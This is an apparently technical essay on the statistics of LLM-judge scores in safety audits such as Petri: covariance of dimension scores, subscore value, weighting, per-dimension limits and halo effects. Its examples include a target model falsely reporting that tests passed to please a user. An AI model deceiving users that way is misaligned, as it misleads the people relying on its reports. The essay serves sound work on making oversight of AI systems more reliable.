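Multivariate generalizability theory analyzes several scores together and treats the dimensions as a fixed facet, because a repeat of the evaluation would use new scenarios, runs and judges but the same rubric. Each source of variance then has a matrix instead of a single variance. The diagonal holds the variance of each dimension, and the other cells hold the covariances between dimensions, which are positive when two dimensions tend to be high or low together. In the matrix for target models, a positive covariance between deception and sycophancy means that models that deceive more also tend to be more sycophantic. In the matrix for runs, it means that a run with unusually high deception scores also tends to have high sycophancy scores.

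Huebner and colleagues analyzed the scores that two trained raters gave 419 texts by Norwegian schoolchildren on eight scales. The correlations between the pupils' universe scores ranged from 0.57 to 1.00. Universe scores for organization and sentence construction correlated at 1.00, so pupils ranked the same on both. Spelling was the most distinct scale, correlating at most 0.65 with any other.

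Ordinary software for single scores is enough to estimate the covariances. The evaluator fits the same statistical model to the deception scores, to the sycophancy scores and to the sum of the two. For each source,

covariance = (component for the sum − component for deception − component for sycophancy) / 2.

This is exact if the table is complete and the evaluator uses the mean-square method and keeps any negative estimates. Petri's 38 dimensions form 703 pairs, so it makes sense to start with the pairs whose difference or total someone will use. The error covariances are estimated from every transcript, but a study with few target models gives poor estimates of the universe-score covariances, as it does of σ²<sub>M</sub>.

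### Linked errors

Errors on different dimensions are correlated when the same chance event affects several scores. Many exams avoid this. In the US Multistate Bar Examination, each question belongs to one of six subjects, so a lucky guess on a contracts question doesn't affect the torts score. Yin (2004), in *A Multivariate Generalizability Analysis of the Multistate Bar Examination*, therefore set all error covariances between subjects to zero.

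A Petri audit has the opposite design, since one judge scores every dimension from one transcript. If the auditor presses the target model unusually hard, the deception and sycophancy scores may both be worse. If the judge misreads a tool's output, the mistake can affect every score that depends on that output. Halo makes the errors still more correlated across dimensions. Scoring each dimension in a separate judge call would remove only part of this correlation, because the calls would still share the transcript and the judge model.

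In the Norwegian data, correlations between rating errors on different scales were modest, from 0.02 to 0.32. But each pupil contributed only one text, so the analysis counts a good day that raised all eight scores as ability rather than correlated error. An evaluation with several conversations per target model would count such variation between conversations as error.

### A two-dimension example

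Suppose an evaluator averages each target model's scores for deception and sycophancy over all scenarios, runs and judges. The values below are invented and the same for both dimensions.

| | Universe scores | Errors | Observed averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each dimension | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Covariance between the dimensions | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the universe scores is 0.5 / 1.0, or 0.50. The observed correlation is 0.8 / 1.4, or 0.571. Random error normally makes an observed correlation too low, but here the shared error makes it too high.

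The usual correction for unreliability moves the estimate further from the true correlation of 0.50. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Both reliabilities are 1.0 / 1.4, or 0.714, so the corrected correlation is 0.571 / 0.714 = 0.80. The correction is too high because it assumes that errors on the two dimensions are uncorrelated, and so treats the whole observed covariance of 0.8 as real. An evaluator who sees 0.80 may conclude that the dimensions largely measure the same thing, although with a true correlation of 0.50, many models could deceive without flattering.

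The mean of the two scores has a universe-score variance of (1.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.75 and an error variance of (0.4 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.35. Its reliability is 0.75 / 1.10, or 0.682, which is lower than that of either dimension alone. For the difference between the scores, the covariances are subtracted. The universe-score variance is 1.0 + 1.0 − 2 × 0.5 = 1.0, the error variance is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2, and the reliability is 1.0 / 1.2, or 0.833.

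| | Correct value | If the errors really were unlinked | If the evaluator wrongly assumes they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between universe scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reliability of the mean | 0.682 | 0.789 | 0.818 |
| Reliability of the difference | 0.833 | 0.556 | 0.333 |

Linked errors make the mean less reliable and the difference more reliable because a shared error moves both scores the same way. If a bad run adds half a point to each score, the mean rises by half a point and the difference doesn't change. Unlinked errors partly cancel in the mean but accumulate in the difference. The last column of the table would mislead a developer, who would trust the total too much and might discard a profile that is quite reliable.

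Correlated errors don't guarantee a reliable difference, however. Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003) gives a made-up data set with two criteria whose universe scores correlate at 0.87 and whose errors correlate at 0.51. The separate scores have coefficients of 0.64 and 0.59, but their difference has a coefficient of only 0.30, because the two criteria measure nearly the same thing and there is little true difference to detect. If the errors were uncorrelated, the coefficient would be 0.17.

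For profiles with more than two dimensions, Brennan's report gives an index called *G*, the share of the variation within a typical observed profile that comes from universe scores. In the same data *G* is 0.65, but most of the variation comes from a difference between the two criteria's averages that is common to everyone. Leaving out that difference lowers *G* to the earlier figure of 0.30. On a safety rubric, nearly every model will score higher for sycophancy than for blackmail, so *G* could be high even if the test couldn't distinguish one model's profile from another's. An evaluator who wants to describe how models differ should subtract each dimension's average across models before calculating *G*.

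### When a judge favors a target model

Subtracting one dimension's score from another's cancels a shared error only if the error is the same size on both, and a judge's bias in favor of a target model may differ in size between dimensions. Suppose a judge's bias toward Model A's tone lowers its deception scores by 1.0 but its sycophancy scores by only 0.2. Model A will then look 0.8 points less deceptive, relative to its sycophancy, than it should. An evaluator who uses only this judge would mistake the bias for a real difference in the model's behavior, just as they would with a single score.

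In the two-dimension example, suppose that favoritism by the only judge accounts for 0.25 of each universe-score variance and 0.05 of the covariance. It contributes 0.25 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.40 to the variance of the difference. Only 0.60 of the supposed universe-score variance of 1.0 would generalize to other judges, and the coefficient would fall from 0.833 to 0.60 / 1.20 = 0.50.

Some evidence suggests that raters' favoritism carries over from one part of a test to another. In the Mandarin exam data from Song and colleagues, raters who favored a particular student's stories also tended to favor that student's emails. The covariance was 0.028 for human raters and 0.071 for language models, though the second figure is larger than the corresponding variances allow, so its exact size means little. If judges of safety transcripts behave the same way, some of their favoritism will cancel when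 a developer compares one target model's scores across dimensions, but all of it will remain when the developer compares two models on one dimension or on the total score.

A second judge can expose the first judge's bias only if it doesn't share that bias. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language-model judges with two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. It checked the judges' ratings of essays, chatbot replies and other texts against human labels. When a decision model was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time. The study didn't test for favoritism toward particular target models, but it gives good reason not to treat agreement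 between judges as proof that a profile is right. Showing that a profile is right requires human scores for the same transcripts on each dimension.

### Whether a dimension score adds anything to the total

Examination boards are often under pressure to report subscores, which are separate scores for parts of a test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed guidelines for deciding when a subscore is worth reporting. A subscore has added value if it estimates the candidate's true subscore more accurately than the total score does. Accuracy is measured by the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), which equals the squared correlation between the estimate and the true subscore. When the estimate is based on the observed subscore alone, the PRMSE is the subscore's reliability.

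Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, applied the method to a US test for prospective schoolteachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects:

| Subject | Reliability of the subscore | PRMSE of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Only the mathematics score predicts knowledge of its subject better than the total does. For science, the total is the better predictor, because the subjects overlap and the total has four times as many questions.

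They also showed that short subscores can mislead. They built three similar tests from the same questions, each with ten mathematics and ten science questions. On the first test, 373 candidates did poorly in mathematics and well in science. On the second, only 49% of them scored higher in science than in mathematics. A teacher who had used the first result to plan extra lessons would often have chosen the wrong subject.

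Subscores often fail this test. Sinharay and colleagues describe a survey of 25 exams, 16 of which had no subscore with added value. In simulations, a subscore generally needed about 20 questions and a true correlation with the other subscores below about 0.85 to have added value.

The same question applies to a safety rubric. Is a target model's deception score a better guide to its deception than its total is? In the two-dimension example, the sum of the two scores has a variance of 1.4 + 1.4 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.4. Its PRMSE for deception is

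(1.0 + 0.5)² / (1.0 × 4.4) = 0.511,

where 0.5 is the universe-score covariance. The deception score's own reliability is 0.714, so it adds a great deal.

The standard formula would give the opposite answer. Brennan (2011), in *Utility Indexes for Decisions about Subscores*, sets out the derivation, and one of its steps replaces the universe-score covariance with the observed covariance. That is legitimate when errors are unlinked. Here it gives

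(1.0 + 0.8)² / (1.0 × 4.4) = 0.736,

which is above 0.714, so the evaluator would drop the deception score in favor of a total that is much worse at the job.

A popular shortcut has the same weakness. Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, estimate the ratio of the two accuracies as

1.15 + 0.51 × (reliability of the subscore) − 0.67 × (corrected correlation with the rest of the test),

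where a value above 1 means that the subscore is worth reporting. With the true correlation of 0.50 the result is 1.18. With the falsely corrected 0.80 it is 0.98. Evaluators who use either method on a rubric therefore need the error covariances first.

A more direct check, which needs no formula, is to divide the scenarios into two halves and have different judges score each half. The deception score adds value if its first-half value predicts the deception score in the second half better than the first half's total score does. If each half had the variances in the example, the two correlations would be 0.714 and 0.604. Telling such values apart takes many target models, and five or ten provide only weak evidence. Sinharay (2019) shows how to test statistically whether a subscore's advantage could be due to chance.

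The value-added test measures average accuracy across candidates, which is a more serious limitation for safety than for exams. If only one target model in 30 ever uses blackmail, the blackmail scores may rank models so unreliably that the test result favors dropping those scores, but the developer still needs to know about that one model. For rare and severe conduct, the evaluator should report the number of transcripts in which it occurred, regardless of the test result.

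### Nominal and effective weights

An overall score is a weighted average, and the weights that the evaluator chooses are its nominal weights. A dimension's effective weight is its share of the variance in the total:

effective weight = nominal weight × covariance of the dimension with the total / variance of the total.

Nominal and effective weights can differ greatly. Suppose sycophancy scores have a variance of 4.0 across target models, blackmail scores have a variance of 0.25, and the covariance is 0.2. With nominal weights of 50% each, the effective weights are 90% and 10%. The total then ranks models almost entirely by sycophancy, even though the evaluator meant to count both equally. Dividing each dimension's scores by their standard deviation would fix this, but it would also quadruple the noise in the blackmail scores relative to the sycophancy scores.

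Overlapping dimensions have a similar effect. If a rubric has five dimensions for varieties of misuse and one for deception, an unweighted average gives misuse five-sixths (83%) of the nominal weight. If all six have the same variance, the five misuse dimensions correlate at 0.5 with each other, and deception is uncorrelated with them, the effective weight of misuse is 94%. Evaluators can therefore change the meaning of a total by splitting one dimension into several. On a Petri rubric, they also have to reverse-score dimensions such as "admirable" and leave out the ones that describe the quality of the audit.

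Some dimensions shouldn't simply be added together. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, points out that a plain weighted sum assumes that each criterion contributes independently, although some criteria matter only if others are met. For example, a safety warning should earn a model credit when it accompanies a legitimate answer, but it shouldn't offset the harm of working instructions for a weapon.

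The reliability of a total also depends on how its scores are weighted, and extra scores lower it if they take too much weight from better ones. For the emails in the Mandarin exam, Song and colleagues found that one human and one language model gave more reliable scores than one human and two language models. The raters were weighted equally, so the second language model reduced the human's weight from a half to a third.

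### Limits for single dimensions

An average can hide a severe failure on one dimension. Suppose a rubric has ten dimensions, each scored from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). If Model A scores 2 on every dimension, while Model B scores 10 on help with weapons and 1 on the other nine, their averages are 2.0 and 1.9, so Model B looks slightly safer. With 38 dimensions, going from the best to the worst score on one of them changes the average by only 0.24 points.

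Changing the weights in an average doesn't stop a high score from making up for a low one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves this for a test that gives judges two scores, each from 0 to 1. A judge that never reads its input can get 1 on one score and 0 on the other. If both count equally, its average is 0.5, and it passes if the pass mark is lower. Unequal weights make it easier to pass by doing well on the score with more weight. The paper instead sets a minimum for one of the scores in advance and treats the other as uninterpretable if a judge falls below that minimum.

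On most safety rubrics, higher scores are worse, so the equivalent rule sets an upper limit for each dimension. A target model that exceeds any limit fails, however good its other scores are. This matches how developers think about severe harm, since they would not accept a model that helps with weapons in exchange for one that flatters users less.

Setting a separate limit for each dimension can fail acceptable models. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of exceeding each of 20 limits through measurement error, and the errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of exceeding at least one. The chance is lower if the errors are positively correlated, because the false failures then tend to fall on the same models, but it stays above 5% unless they always coincide. It is therefore better to set limits only for dimensions on which a failure would stop a release, and to have people read the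 transcripts behind each breach.

The limit should apply to single transcripts as well as to averages, since a few severe failures barely move an average over many transcripts.

### Reporting a profile, a total or both

A profile is better when the reader has a particular use in mind, but one with 38 separate scores can lead readers to interpret differences that are only noise. Sinharay and colleagues recommend combining subscores that are too weak to report separately, such as theory and applications in physics. An evaluator could likewise merge closely related misuse dimensions and keep a separate count of the most severe cases.

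Sinharay and colleagues also recommend considering a weighted average of the subscore and the total, which is often more accurate than either. In their example, a candidate who scored 12 out of 30 in mathematics but had a nearly average total gets an estimated mathematics score of 14.4. The method improves accuracy across all candidates by pulling unusual subscores toward the values predicted from the total. On a safety rubric, the developer may be looking for those unusual scores, so the original score should appear next to any adjusted one.

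Linked errors also weaken the case for borrowing from other dimensions. In the two-dimension example, the best estimate of a model's deception uses a weight of 0.76 for its deception score and −0.08 for its sycophancy score. The second weight is negative because a high sycophancy score partly reflects error that also raised the deception score. Including the sycophancy score raises accuracy only from 0.714 to 0.720. An evaluator who assumed unlinked errors would use weights of 0.58 and 0.24 and would get a less accurate estimate than from the deception score alone.

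A total score is useful for tracking successive versions of a model with the same instrument, or for choosing which models to examine more closely. It is a weak basis for a release decision, and Gringras's very uncertain result for a composite of four benchmarks gives no reason for more confidence. Anyone who publishes a total should report its standard error, calculated from the full error covariance matrix. In the two-dimension example, the relative standard error of the mean is √0.35, or 0.59 points, but ignoring the covariance between the errors would give 0.45.

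## Measuring and reducing halo

Errors on different dimensions are correlated partly because a judge's general impression of a transcript affects every score. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their subordinates' physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more highly and more evenly correlated than he thought the men's real qualities could be.

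Later researchers distinguished two causes of such correlations. True halo comes from the conduct itself. For example, a target model that invents a successful test result to please its user both deceives and flatters. Illusory halo comes from the rater. A judge that notices the invented result may also give a bad score for cooperation with misuse, even though the user never asked for anything harmful.

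### Why raw correlations are not enough

For any two dimensions,

observed covariance = covariance in the conduct + covariance added by the raters.

A correlation of 0.60 between deception and sycophancy scores could all be true halo, meaning that the two behaviors really do occur together, or 0.20 could come from the conduct and 0.40 from the judge. Scoring more transcripts would make the 0.60 more precise but would not show how much comes from each source. In the essay data from Sunkavalli, raw correlations between the parts of the rubric ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and from 0.54 to 0.74 for trained people marking different essays. Much of this correlation is probably real, because good writers tend to do well on everything.

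Experiments with human raters suggest that raw correlations between ratings are a poor guide to correlations in the conduct being rated. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated sets of videotapes in which the true correlations between qualities varied widely, but only extreme differences in those correlations reliably changed the correlations between ratings. Berman and Kenny (1976) found in *Correlational bias in observer ratings* that people's assumptions about which traits go together biased their ratings by about the same amount whatever the actual correlation.

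*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) proposed that applied researchers stop using halo indices as outcome measures, because nobody had found a way to separate true from illusory halo and the consequences of halo were often unclear. AI evaluators are better able to separate the two, since they can change one thing in a transcript and have the judge score it again with no memory of the original. The consequences are also clearer for them, because a judge that overlooks a lie in a friendly, helpful transcript has missed what the audit was meant to find.

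### Residual correlations

One test removes the general level of each transcript before correlating the dimensions. The evaluator fits the many-facet Rasch model and computes the residuals, which are the actual scores minus the model's predictions. If the model predicts a 4 for deception and a 3 for sycophancy but the judge gives a 6 and a 5, both residuals are +2. The evaluator standardizes the residuals, correlates them across transcripts for every pair of dimensions, and averages the correlations for each judge. A positive average means that when the judge is unexpectedly harsh on one dimension, it tends to be unexpectedly harsh on the others too.

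This test can produce both false positives and false negatives. The Rasch model uses a single number for how bad a transcript is, so a real connection between two particular dimensions, such as misuse and terrorism, stays in the residuals and looks like halo. If all the judges share a mistaken general impression, the model treats that impression as how bad the transcript really is and removes it from the residuals, so the test misses the halo.

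The halo estimate also depends on which other raters are in the analysis. With a single judge and five dimensions, the model estimates each transcript's level from that judge's own scores, so the five residuals sum to roughly zero and their average correlation is about −1/4 however strong the halo is. With *N* equally weighted raters whose impressions are independent, the model attributes about 1/*N* of each rater's halo covariance to the transcript's level, which is half with two raters and a thirteenth with 13.

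Sunkavalli's halo results show how much this matters. The preregistered analysis compared the judges' residual correlations on Brazilian essays with those of trained people on two sets of English essays. A later check had judges and people score the same English essays on the same traits, and analyzed all the raters of each set together.

| Comparison | Judges | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered, different essays | mean 0.264, range 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
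| Same essays, first English set | median 0.19, range 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second English set | median 0.37, range 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The preregistered comparison suggested that judges have more halo than people. Their mean of 0.264 was 0.116 above the pooled human figure of 0.148, just over the planned margin of 0.10. But the two groups scored different essays in different languages with different rubrics. The human figures also came from an analysis with only two raters, which would understate their halo by about half.

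On the same essays, the difference reversed. No judge had a higher residual correlation than the more halo-prone of the two people on either set. The people's residual correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, although the essays and their scores had not changed. Sunkavalli ran this check after seeing the first result and considers the question unresolved.

The second comparison may be unfair to the people because it included 11 judges and only two people, so the estimated quality of each essay depended mostly on the judges. If the judges shared a mistaken impression, it would largely vanish from their residuals and appear in the people's, with the opposite sign. The results give no good evidence that judges have more halo than trained people, but they don't establish that judges have less.

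The differences between judges are easier to interpret because all 12 judges scored the same Brazilian essays in one analysis. Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest residual correlations, at 0.15, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest, at 0.49. An evaluator who wants separate dimension scores should therefore compare candidate judges on halo as well as on strictness and agreement with people.

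### Same judge or different judges

Another test needs no Rasch model. The evaluator correlates one judge's deception scores with the same judge's sycophancy scores, and then with a different judge's sycophancy scores for the same transcripts. Suppose that two judges each score every transcript twice, rating all the dimensions in each call. The invented results are:

| Source of the deception and sycophancy scores | Correlation |
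|---|---|
| The same call | 0.60 |
| Two calls to the same judge | 0.50 |
| Two different judges | 0.35 |

The drop from 0.60 to 0.50 comes from impressions that arise in one call but not the next. The further drop to 0.35 comes from impressions that one judge forms consistently and the other doesn't. Each row should average over both judges and both ways of pairing them, so that random error lowers all three correlations equally.

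The remaining 0.35 is the true correlation plus any halo that the two judges share. Judges might share halo because they make the same assumptions about which traits go together, which is the reason Berman and Kenny identified in people. If both judges assume that a flattering model is also dishonest, one judge's flattery scores will correlate with the other's dishonesty scores even where flattery and dishonesty are uncorrelated in the models' conduct.

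Rao and Callison-Burch found some evidence that different judges may share halo. On all seven of their data sets with graded criteria, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human labels. For one set of assistant replies, the average weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and labels. Noisy labels or a shared difference in strictness could produce the same pattern, so the result doesn't prove shared halo, but it does mean that an evaluator can't treat the correlation between different judges as the true one.

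For safety scores, both correlation tests need a sample with plenty of misconduct. If 95 of 100 transcripts score 1 on every dimension, the other five largely determine the correlations. The anchor set used for calibration is a better sample than an ordinary audit if it includes transcripts that are bad on one dimension and good on others.

### Edited transcripts

An evaluator can detect a bias that all judges share by editing a transcript so that only one dimension should change. Suppose a coding assistant correctly tells its user that two tests failed. The evaluator changes the message to say that all the tests passed, leaves everything else alone, and has the judge score both versions. If the deception score rises from 2 to 7 and the sycophancy score from 2 to 3.5, the spillover is the 1.5-point rise in sycophancy divided by the 5-point rise in deception, or 0.30. The sycophancy score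 should not have changed, so the rise is an error even if every other judge makes the same mistake.

One pair of transcripts is weak evidence, because scores vary between calls. The formula for the number of anchors also gives the number of pairs needed if the smallest meaningful change in the sycophancy score replaces the smallest shift between judge versions. Overall dimensions such as "concerning" should change after the edit, so they don't belong in the calculation.

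It is hard to make an edit that affects only one dimension. In the coding example, someone could argue that the assistant hid the test failures in order to please the user, in which case the sycophancy score should rise too. People should check each edit against the rubric before any judge sees it, preferably one dimension at a time so that their own general impressions have less influence. An edited message may also be inconsistent with later parts of the conversation. Finally, the test detects only the halo caused by the kind of edit used, so a judge that passes when the edit adds lies about test results might still let rudeness affect its scores on unrelated dimensions.

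The reverse edit changes the target model's manner but not its conduct. The style experiment by Eiras and colleagues comes close to this, but its judges gave only one harm verdict, so it could not measure spillover between dimensions.

### Agreement with people on each dimension

*Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) shows why agreement between a judge's scores and human scores on each dimension isn't enough to rule out halo. The study used 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners, with human scores for overall quality and ten aspects. The reference scores came from 12 raters, chosen from 80 for their consistency. Three language models scored each aspect in response to its own prompt and gave an overall score separately.

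The table shows how strongly the models' scores correlated with the human scores for three aspects. In each cell, the first figure is for a model asked about that aspect, and the second is for the same model asked only for an overall score.

| Model | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.848 / 0.927 | 0.810 / 0.921 | 0.340 / 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 / 0.738 | 0.769 / 0.764 | 0.457 / 0.754 |
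| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.814 / 0.758 | 0.824 / 0.771 | 0.554 / 0.724 |

In five of the nine comparisons, the judge's overall score predicted the human score for an aspect better than the judge's score for that aspect did. GPT-4.1's overall score predicted human ratings of willingness to communicate far better than its rating of that aspect did. A judge can therefore agree closely with people on every dimension while measuring only general quality.

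This could happen because the human scores hardly separated the aspects. The human overall score correlated with these three aspects at 0.976 to 0.993. Part of that may be halo, since the raters were told to score each essay as a whole before scoring its parts. Averaging the scores of 12 raters doesn't remove halo that they all share. Evaluators who collect anchor scores should therefore have people score the specific dimensions before any overall one.

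Bannò and colleagues propose a stricter check within each essay. They standardize the scores on each aspect, subtract the essay's average, and test whether the judge finds the same relative strengths and weaknesses as the reference. They measure agreement with *F*<sub>0.5</sub>, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of real cases found and gives more weight to the first. A perfect score is 100, and flagging every essay would score about 12.

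GPT-4.1 averaged 33.7 for weaknesses and 32.0 for strengths, compared with 31.4 and 34.6 for a single human rater. GPT-4.1 picked up some real differences within essays, about as well as one human rater, but these results were much less impressive than its correlations. The average of two human raters beat all three models. The human raters had a small advantage because their own scores formed part of the reference.

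The same check works on safety profiles. An evaluator can subtract each transcript's average score from its score on each dimension, then see whether the judge's scores and the human anchor scores still agree about which dimensions are unusually bad. If the agreement disappears, the judge's separate scores add little to an overall score.

### Separate calls

The most direct remedy is to score each dimension in a separate call, so that the judge doesn't produce the other scores at the same time. An old precedent for human raters is the handbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, which advises them to judge everyone on one ability before moving on to the next.

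Sunkavalli tested scoring each of the five parts of the rubric in a separate call, using six inexpensive judges and 125 Brazilian essays. This took 3,750 calls, compared with 750 for scoring the parts together. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This is the best direct evidence for any of the remedies, but Sunkavalli added the test after the preregistered work and did not report whether the separate scores were closer to human scores.

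*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that a judge's verdicts are affected by the other criteria in the same call. It compared verdicts on medical, scientific and general answers when a judge scored one criterion at a time and when it scored them all together. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict both ways on 89% of the medical criteria, but its verdicts matched on every criterion for only 36% of the answers. Repeated runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation was not the cause.

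The interference grew with the number of criteria. When Qwen3-32B scored scientific answers from 0 to 4, its scores with two criteria in one call differed by an average of 0.20 points from those it gave when scoring each criterion separately. With eight criteria, the average difference was 0.36 points. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* likewise argues that each added dimension creates more ways for criteria to interfere. Neither source shows how large the effect would be with Petri's 38 dimensions.

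Interference is broader than halo because the other criteria can push scores apart as well as together. In one example, scoring three criteria jointly raised a comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered a factuality score from 3 to 2. An evaluator can easily run the study's four tests on a safety judge by comparing separate with joint scoring, increasing the number of dimensions, changing their order, and adding irrelevant criteria. Any change in a score that should have stayed the same is interference.

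Separate scores aren't always more accurate. On the medical answers, the two larger Qwen models agreed slightly more with GPT-4.1, the reference, when they scored each criterion separately (0.830 versus 0.815 for the largest), but the two smaller models agreed less (0.729 versus 0.773 for Qwen3-8B). GPT-4.1 is itself a judge, so this comparison doesn't test accuracy against human opinion. According to the study, the other criteria may sometimes provide useful context. For example, a judge that also has to score sycophancy may be less likely to count flattery as deception.

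Separate calls also don't remove a general impression that comes from the transcript itself. Bannò and colleagues gave their models a separate prompt for every aspect, yet several of the aspect scores were worse than an overall score. Rao and Callison-Burch found that their judges tended to make the same mistakes with or without separate calls.

The cost of judging each dimension in a separate call depends on the length of the transcripts. Rao and Callison-Burch report that judging one criterion at a time raised costs by a much smaller factor than the number of requests. But audit transcripts can be far longer than the texts in their study, and the judge must process the whole transcript in each call. Scoring 38 dimensions separately with the 362 transcripts and three judges of *Petri 2.0* would take 41,268 calls per target model, up from 1,086. Prompt caching would reduce the added cost.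 If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, the input for 38 calls about one transcript costs 4.7 times as much as the input for a single call, instead of 38 times.

Most evaluators don't need to score every dimension in a separate call. If five of 38 dimensions can block a release, the judge can score each of those five in its own call and the other 33 together, for six calls per transcript.

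### Evidence and concrete anchors

Improving the judge's instructions is an easier way to reduce halo. *RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had language models score answers from 0 to 4 on eight qualities, such as valid reasoning, completeness and clarity. With an older prompt, the highest correlation between two qualities was 1.000, so one score added no information to the other. With a new prompt, the highest correlation was 0.362, and the average fell from 0.378 to 0.195.

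The new prompt ties scores to specific behavior. For example, a 4 requires extra rigor, such as rechecking a calculation or pointing out an ambiguity, and the reasoning score can't exceed 1 if any step doesn't follow. The judge must also list two strengths and two weaknesses before scoring and give a supporting sentence for each score. Chen and colleagues did not test these features separately, so it isn't clear which helped.

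Lower correlations also don't prove that the scores improved, because random error lowers correlations too. In an audit, a second judge preferred the answer that scored higher under the new prompt in 79% of clear cases for reasoning but only 56% for conciseness, where guessing would give 50%. The conciseness score may therefore be distinct from the others partly because it is noisy. After any change meant to reduce halo, an evaluator should check both that the correlations have fallen and that agreement with human scores on each dimension has not dropped.

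Requiring evidence has a weakness when the judge scores every dimension in one call, because the text it writes about one dimension becomes part of the input for the next. In an analysis of ten samples, *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found that a judge's analysis of the second criterion drew substantially on its analysis of the first. The judge might also choose a score from its general impression and then find a quotation to support it.

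Petri's judge already cites messages by number, so if it cites the same message for deception, sycophancy and misuse, a person can read that message and decide whether it shows all three. Asking the judge for evidence before the score and giving it concrete anchors for each dimension adds little to the cost of a call. The main expense is the expert time needed to write and test 38 sets of anchors.

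### Different judges for different dimensions

If one judge scores deception and another scores sycophancy, neither judge's private impression of a model can affect both scores. In the invented example, the correlation would fall from 0.60 to 0.35. But differences in strictness between the judges would then distort every profile. If the deception judge is lenient and the sycophancy judge is strict, all target models will look more sycophantic than deceptive. Each dimension would also depend on a single judge, which would limit its reliability.

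Having several judges score every dimension and averaging their scores is usually better than dividing the dimensions among them. Suppose the scores have a variance of 1, so that the correlations in the example are also covariances. The covariance between deception and sycophancy is 0.25 higher when the same judge scores both than when different judges do. Averaging the scores of three judges reduces this excess to 0.25 / 3, or about 0.08, and gives each dimension three judges instead of one. It requires the same number of transcript readings as having three judges each score a third of the rubric. Neither arrangement removes the halo that all the judges share.

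### Evidence from safety transcripts

None of these studies used safety audit transcripts. Sunkavalli used essays, as did Bannò and colleagues, while Chen and colleagues used benchmark answers and pairs of chatbot replies. The interference study used answers to medical, scientific and general questions. An audit transcript is longer, often contains only one or two bad messages, and may come from a target model that is trying to make a good impression. Halo could be stronger in such transcripts, or weaker if the misconduct is blatant and easy to assign to one dimension.

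A team can measure halo in its own rubric at modest cost. With 100 anchor transcripts, two judges and five important dimensions, scoring the dimensions together takes 200 calls and scoring them separately takes 1,000. Editing each transcript once and scoring the new versions both ways doubles the total to 2,400 calls, which would cost about $10 at the average price in Sunkavalli's study, about 0.4 cents per call. Long transcripts might raise this to a few hundred dollars, probably still less than paying people to write and check the 100 edits.

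## Testing whether the dimensions are distinct

Even a judge with no halo effect could give two dimensions nearly the same scores, because the behaviors they describe may occur together. To find out how many different things a rubric measures, an evaluator has to examine the correlations among all its dimensions. The evaluator must first decide whether to correlate scores across transcripts or across target models.

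### Correlations across transcripts and across models

Suppose three target models each run one easy scenario and one hard one, with these invented scores for deception and sycophancy:

| | Easy scenario | Hard scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 3 | 5 and 7 | 3 and 5 |
| Model B | 2 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 4 and 4 |
| Model C | 3 and 1 | 7 and 5 | 5 and 3 |

Across the six transcripts, deception and sycophancy correlate at +0.71, because the hard scenario brings out more of both. Across the three model averages, they correlate at −1.00, because the models that deceive more are less sycophantic. Both figures are correct, but only the second helps a developer judge whether one score could replace the other when choosing a model.

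Transcripts are the right unit for testing whether a judge can tell two kinds of conduct apart, but not for drawing conclusions about models. Evaluators may use them for that anyway, because they usually have hundreds of transcripts and only a few target models. Subtracting each scenario's average from its scores helps. In the example, it changes the correlation across transcripts to −1.00.

### Factor analysis

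Factor analysis looks for a few unobserved variables, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many scores. With one factor, target model *m*'s standardized score on dimension *d* is

z<sub>md</sub> = λ<sub>d</sub>F<sub>m</sub> + u<sub>md</sub>,

where F<sub>m</sub> is the model's level on the factor, λ<sub>d</sub> is the dimension's loading (how strongly it reflects the factor), and u<sub>md</sub> is everything specific to that dimension, including error. The correlation between two dimensions should then equal the product of their loadings. If deception, sycophancy and misuse have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their correlations should be 0.72, 0.45 and 0.40. When a rubric has four or more dimensions and the correlations clearly depart from this pattern, one factor isn't enough.

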